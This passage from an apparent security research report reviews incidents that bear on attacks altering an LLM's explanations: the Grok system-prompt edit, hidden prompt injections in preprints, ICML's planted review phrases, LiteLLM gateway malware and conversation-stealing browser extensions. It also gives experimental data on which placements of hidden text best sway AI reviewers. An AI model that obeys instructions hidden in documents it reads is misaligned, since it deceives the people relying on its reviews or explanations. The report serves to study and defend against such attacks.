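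Neither scan covered most social media. Both relied on known phrases, so they would miss a page that influences an assistant through invented studies or one-sided arguments instead of commands. In the experiments on prompts, false information and arguments often worked where explicit commands failed, so the scans may have missed the more effective attempts.

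## Reported incidents in deployed systems

The researchers who tested relays and scanned the web were not looking for altered explanations. Companies, journalists and security firms have reported the incidents below, which involve a system prompt, documents that a model reads, gateway software and browser extensions. None of them provides good evidence that an attacker altered an explanation and left the answer unchanged.

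### An edit to Grok's system prompt

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies publicly to posts on Musk's social network, X. On 14 May 2025, it spent several hours talking about "white genocide" in South Africa, regardless of what people had asked. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that one such reply went to a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's statistics. xAI later said that someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, which "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic".

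Fan and colleagues' clinical scenario depends on access to a central template. If xAI's account is right, a single insider used this kind of access in a popular product.

xAI already had a safeguard. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's admission that someone had got around its code review for prompt changes, along with a promise of extra checks on employees. xAI had given the same explanation for an incident in February, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok’s prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) points out, so this was at least the second such change in about three months. A hospital that relies on a rule about who may edit its templates could have the same problem. Software that refuses any edit without a second person's approval would be harder to get around.

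The answers changed in this incident, so it was not an explanation attack. Telling the model to stress certain kinds of evidence would have required the same access, but people would have been less likely to notice. They noticed this change because the replies were public and the subject was obviously out of place. An LLM assisting a doctor replies in private, and a paragraph about a blood clot stays on topic even if it omits the patient's operation.

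Grok's replies were public on X and are not in doubt, but the explanation of their cause depends on xAI's statement. The company blamed an employee without naming the person or disclosing the exact change, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing “white genocide” into conversations*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Grok also described the instructions in its system prompt, but the article treats that account as unreliable because LLMs often make things up.

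xAI has since published Grok's system prompts. This helps outsiders follow the changes that xAI announces, but they cannot easily check that the published prompt is the one in use.

### Instructions hidden in research papers

By early July 2025, reporters at Nikkei Asia had found 17 preprints (papers posted before peer review) containing hidden instructions to AI reviewers, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. Academica's *Researchers embedded AI prompts in preprints to secure favourable reviews* reports that the authors came from 14 universities in eight countries and hid the instructions in white text or tiny fonts. This method requires the reviewer to give the file to an LLM, but the author doesn't need access to the reviewer's software.

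Lin's *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) sorts 18 such manuscripts by the instructions hidden in them. The last column below is inferred from those instructions.

| Request | Manuscripts | Part of the review it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| A positive review, in some cases without any negatives | 10 | Mainly the explanation |
| A recommendation to accept | 3 | The answer, with reasons supplied |
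| Both of these | 2 | Both |
| A review that follows a detailed outline | 3 | Mainly the explanation |

In 13 of the 18 manuscripts, the request was about the content of the review and did not name a decision. The three outlines come closest to an explanation attack, because they told the model which four strengths to praise and included a mild point about code availability. But the authors presumably wanted their papers accepted and would have welcomed a higher score, and a model told to be positive may well raise the score.

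The Decoder (2025) reports that a professor at KAIST in South Korea called hiding instructions in papers unacceptable and announced the withdrawal of one paper, while Waseda University in Japan defended the practice as a response to reviewers who use AI. That defense does not fit well with instructions that ask for praise. *Publish to Perish* distinguishes three reasons to hide instructions in a paper: to stop an LLM from writing a review, to leave a mark that proves an LLM wrote it, and to get a favourable review. A request for praise mainly serves the third. Li and colleagues note that ICLR, the machine-learning conference, now treats hidden instructions to LLMs as research misconduct.

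The instructions were in the files, but there seems to be no public evidence that any of them changed a real review. Academica, citing *Nature*, reports that it is unclear how often LLM reviewers act on them. Reviewers are also unlikely to come forward. Some publishers, such as Elsevier, ban AI in peer review, so a reviewer who reported an odd LLM review could be admitting to breaking the rules.

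### Whether hidden instructions change the score or the criticism

Later experiments do not settle whether the authors' instructions would have worked. In the GPT-4o pilot in *Publish to Perish*, one of these instructions barely changed the ratings, and the reviews still listed weaknesses. In further tests, instructions that others had proposed either had no effect or did worse than the researchers' own, more elaborate ones.

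Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, reports that very simple instructions raised acceptance rates to as high as 100%. But many of the models accepted more than 95% of papers even without the attack. For those models, an attack could add less than five percentage points, so a 100% acceptance rate alone is little evidence of the attack's effect.

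A direct request for a high score has a clearer effect. Zhu and colleagues hid an instruction in papers to give the top rating of 10. GPT-5-mini never gave that rating without the instruction, but gave it to 30% of papers with it. The older GPT-4o-mini gave it to nearly 57% of papers with the instruction. They tested this separately from the request to list only one weakness, so the two results do not show whether the score and the criticism can change independently.

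Li and colleagues' results on placement are more helpful, because they measured both parts of the same reviews. They moved one instruction to four places in papers that Gemini 3 Flash had rated below 8:

| Place in the paper | Rating rose | Fewer weaknesses listed |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 73% | 29% |
| First quarter | 58% | 37% |
| Middle | 58% | 33% |
| Bottom | 91% | 30% |

The rating depended heavily on where the hidden text was placed, but the number of weaknesses listed hardly changed. Varying the wording had the same result. In this model, then, hidden text seems to have affected mainly the score, whereas an explanation attack needs to change the criticism and leave the score alone. However, counting weaknesses is a crude measure that would miss a list that became gentler but stayed the same length.

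An author who hides text in a paper also cannot be sure that the model will read it. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) placed hidden instructions in the conclusions of rejected papers, but one review system had an input limit that usually cut off the conclusion. To test the instruction on that system, the researchers had to add it to the input themselves.

### A conference that planted phrases in reviews

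The organisers of ICML, another machine-learning conference, used the same technique in 2026 to catch reviewers who broke its rules on LLMs. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) describes how they added hidden text to the PDF of every submitted paper. The text, invisible to a person, was an instruction for LLMs to include two particular phrases in their reviews. The organisers chose the phrases from so many possibilities that the chance of picking any given pair was below one in ten billion. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

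In practice, the method caught 506 reviewers, 51 of whom had used LLMs in more than half of their reviews, according to ICML figures quoted in *AI's latest casualty*, a post on the forum LessWrong. ICML rejected just under 500 papers over violations of the policy, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*.

This is the closest thing to an explanation attack in a deployed system. The people who hid the instruction controlled only the document and did not know which LLM each reviewer would use, yet they changed the text of hundreds of submitted reviews. The instruction asked for an extra phrase, not a different rating. It probably did not affect the ratings, but confirming that would require a comparison with reviews of the same papers without the hidden text.

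The organisers' test was not an attack in this report's sense, because its purpose was to identify LLM users, not to change how much anyone trusted a paper. The phrases also had to be harmless enough for reviewers to leave in. Text that argued for or against a paper might have attracted more attention, although people who submit an LLM's review as their own may not read it very carefully. The count of 506 detected reviewers can't be used as a success rate, because the method misses anyone who removed the phrases or whose model ignored the instruction.

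The case also shows that someone other than a document's author can plant text in it. The organisers added theirs after the authors had submitted the papers. Similarly, whoever runs the system that carries referral letters to the hospital could add a line the referring doctor never wrote.

### Malicious code in the LiteLLM gateway

LiteLLM is a popular open-source gateway that connects software to models from many providers. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of it to PyPI, the public library from which developers install Python packages. The project's own account, LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), says that the added code appeared to do the following:

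1. It searched the computer for secrets, including cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys that give access to other machines.
2. It encrypted what it found.
3. It sent the result to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's but did not belong to the project.

FutureSearch (2026), the company that first reported the problem to PyPI, adds that the malware spread to clusters of servers. In the second version, the malware ran whenever Python started, even in programs that did not use LiteLLM.

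As far as anyone has reported, the attackers stole secrets but did not change any prompts, answers or explanations.

The attackers could have done much more, because in both versions they had put code into the file that runs the gateway's server. A gateway can modify any response, as Vaughan notes in *Router-Side Injection*, so they could have added code that deleted a sentence from an explanation.

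An attack on explanations would have been harder, though. Passwords and keys tend to be stored in predictable places, so the same code can steal them from many companies. Products that use LiteLLM presumably present their answers and explanations in many different ways, and an attacker would have to know a product's format to change only the explanation. Such code would be easier to write for one hospital than for everyone who installs the package.

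An attacker who stole a company's cloud password might still be able to edit its prompt templates long after the company removed the malicious package. No report links the incident to an altered template, and LiteLLM told affected users to replace every secret on their systems, which should also prevent such edits.

LiteLLM says only that it believes the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner the project used when preparing new versions. Sources also disagree about how long the malicious code could be downloaded. LiteLLM says it was available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026) and Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* (2026) both say that PyPI blocked the package at 13:38, about three hours after the first upload. The longer period seems more likely because Integrity360 puts the discovery at 11:48, after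 the 40 minutes would have ended.

FutureSearch discovered the malware because of a bug in it. According to Integrity360, the code kept starting copies of itself until it crashed a researcher's computer. Code that only edited explanations would not need to start other programs or send anything to an outside address, so it might have gone undetected for longer.

In its response, LiteLLM compared its earlier packages with the public source code they should have come from. This comparison would expose code that alters explanations as easily as code that steals passwords, because it detects added code regardless of what that code does. It works only if the attackers changed the package but not the source code, as happened here. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) reports that the project found no problems in the 20 most recent versions it checked, and that an outside firm, Veria Labs,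 reviewed that work.

### Browser extensions that copied conversations

Malicious browser extensions have collected people's conversations with chatbots. OX Security's *900K Users Compromised* describes Chrome extensions that imitated a legitimate AI sidebar. The sidebar worked as users expected, but the extensions also copied their ChatGPT and DeepSeek conversations from the page. Security Boulevard's *Widely Used Malicious Extensions Steal ChatGPT, DeepSeek Conversations* (2025) mentions another extension with more than six million users that collected prompts and responses from ten popular AI products. Microsoft investigated extension malware that did the same in Chrome and Edge, and found that its uploads looked much like ordinary browser traffic.

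All of these extensions copied text, and none of the reports describes one that altered it. The attackers could read the model's answers and explanations, but users presumably still saw them as the model had written them.

DomainTools' *OpenAI Anti-Ads Malware* examined a browser extension that ran a script inside ChatGPT's web page and downloaded new rules every 60 minutes from a public code repository. DomainTools points out that the attacker could use these rules to change what the extension did without the user's knowledge. The attacker could probably have rewritten an explanation this way, but this isn't evidence that any conversation was altered.

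The hourly rules would also make a hospital's vetting of extensions less reliable, because the extension could behave well during the review and differently a week later without any change to its own code. Blocking all extensions on the pages where doctors use the assistant would be safer.

A limited search of public reports found no reliable account of an extension or plug-in that rewrote an AI's responses.

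### No confirmed case of a changed explanation with the same answer

The same limited search found no confirmed attack, through any part of the pipeline, that changed only the explanation. To confirm one, an investigator would need to show that someone changed the explanation to influence readers and that the answer stayed the same. The hidden requests for praise had a clear motive, but nobody has produced a review altered by those requests. ICML's phrases appeared in real reviews, but they served a different purpose.

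Such an attack could go unnoticed, because it need not leave the signs that exposed or could have exposed the other incidents:

| Incident | Sign that something was wrong | Would an explanation attack leave it? |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | Public replies on an unrelated subject | Not if the explanation stayed on topic |
| Hidden text in preprints | Instructions in files that anyone could download | Only if the attacker used a public document |
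| LiteLLM | A crashed computer | No, unless the code was faulty |
| Browser extensions | Conversations sent to outside servers | Not if the extension only edited the page |

The reader also sees only one version of the explanation. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis and later learns the truth will probably blame the model.

The reasons an attack might stay hidden are not evidence that one has happened. There would also be no reports if nobody had ever tried one. How strong the lack of reports is as evidence depends on how likely an attack is to be publicly reported. If each attack independently has a 5% chance of being reported, ten attacks would all stay hidden about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), but a hundred would all stay hidden less than 1% of the time. If the chance is only 0.5%, even a hundred would all stay hidden about 61% of the time. Nobody knows the real chance, so the lack of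 reports is evidence against there having been many attacks only if they are reasonably easy to discover.

The people behind the LiteLLM malware and at least some of the extensions could probably have altered explanations, but they reportedly stole passwords and conversations, which can be valuable whoever the victim is. An altered explanation is useful only to someone who cares about a particular decision, such as a company that wants its product chosen or an author who wants a paper accepted. This suggests that ordinary criminals are less likely to attempt such attacks than people with a stake in the outcome, although the evidence comes only from attackers who were caught.
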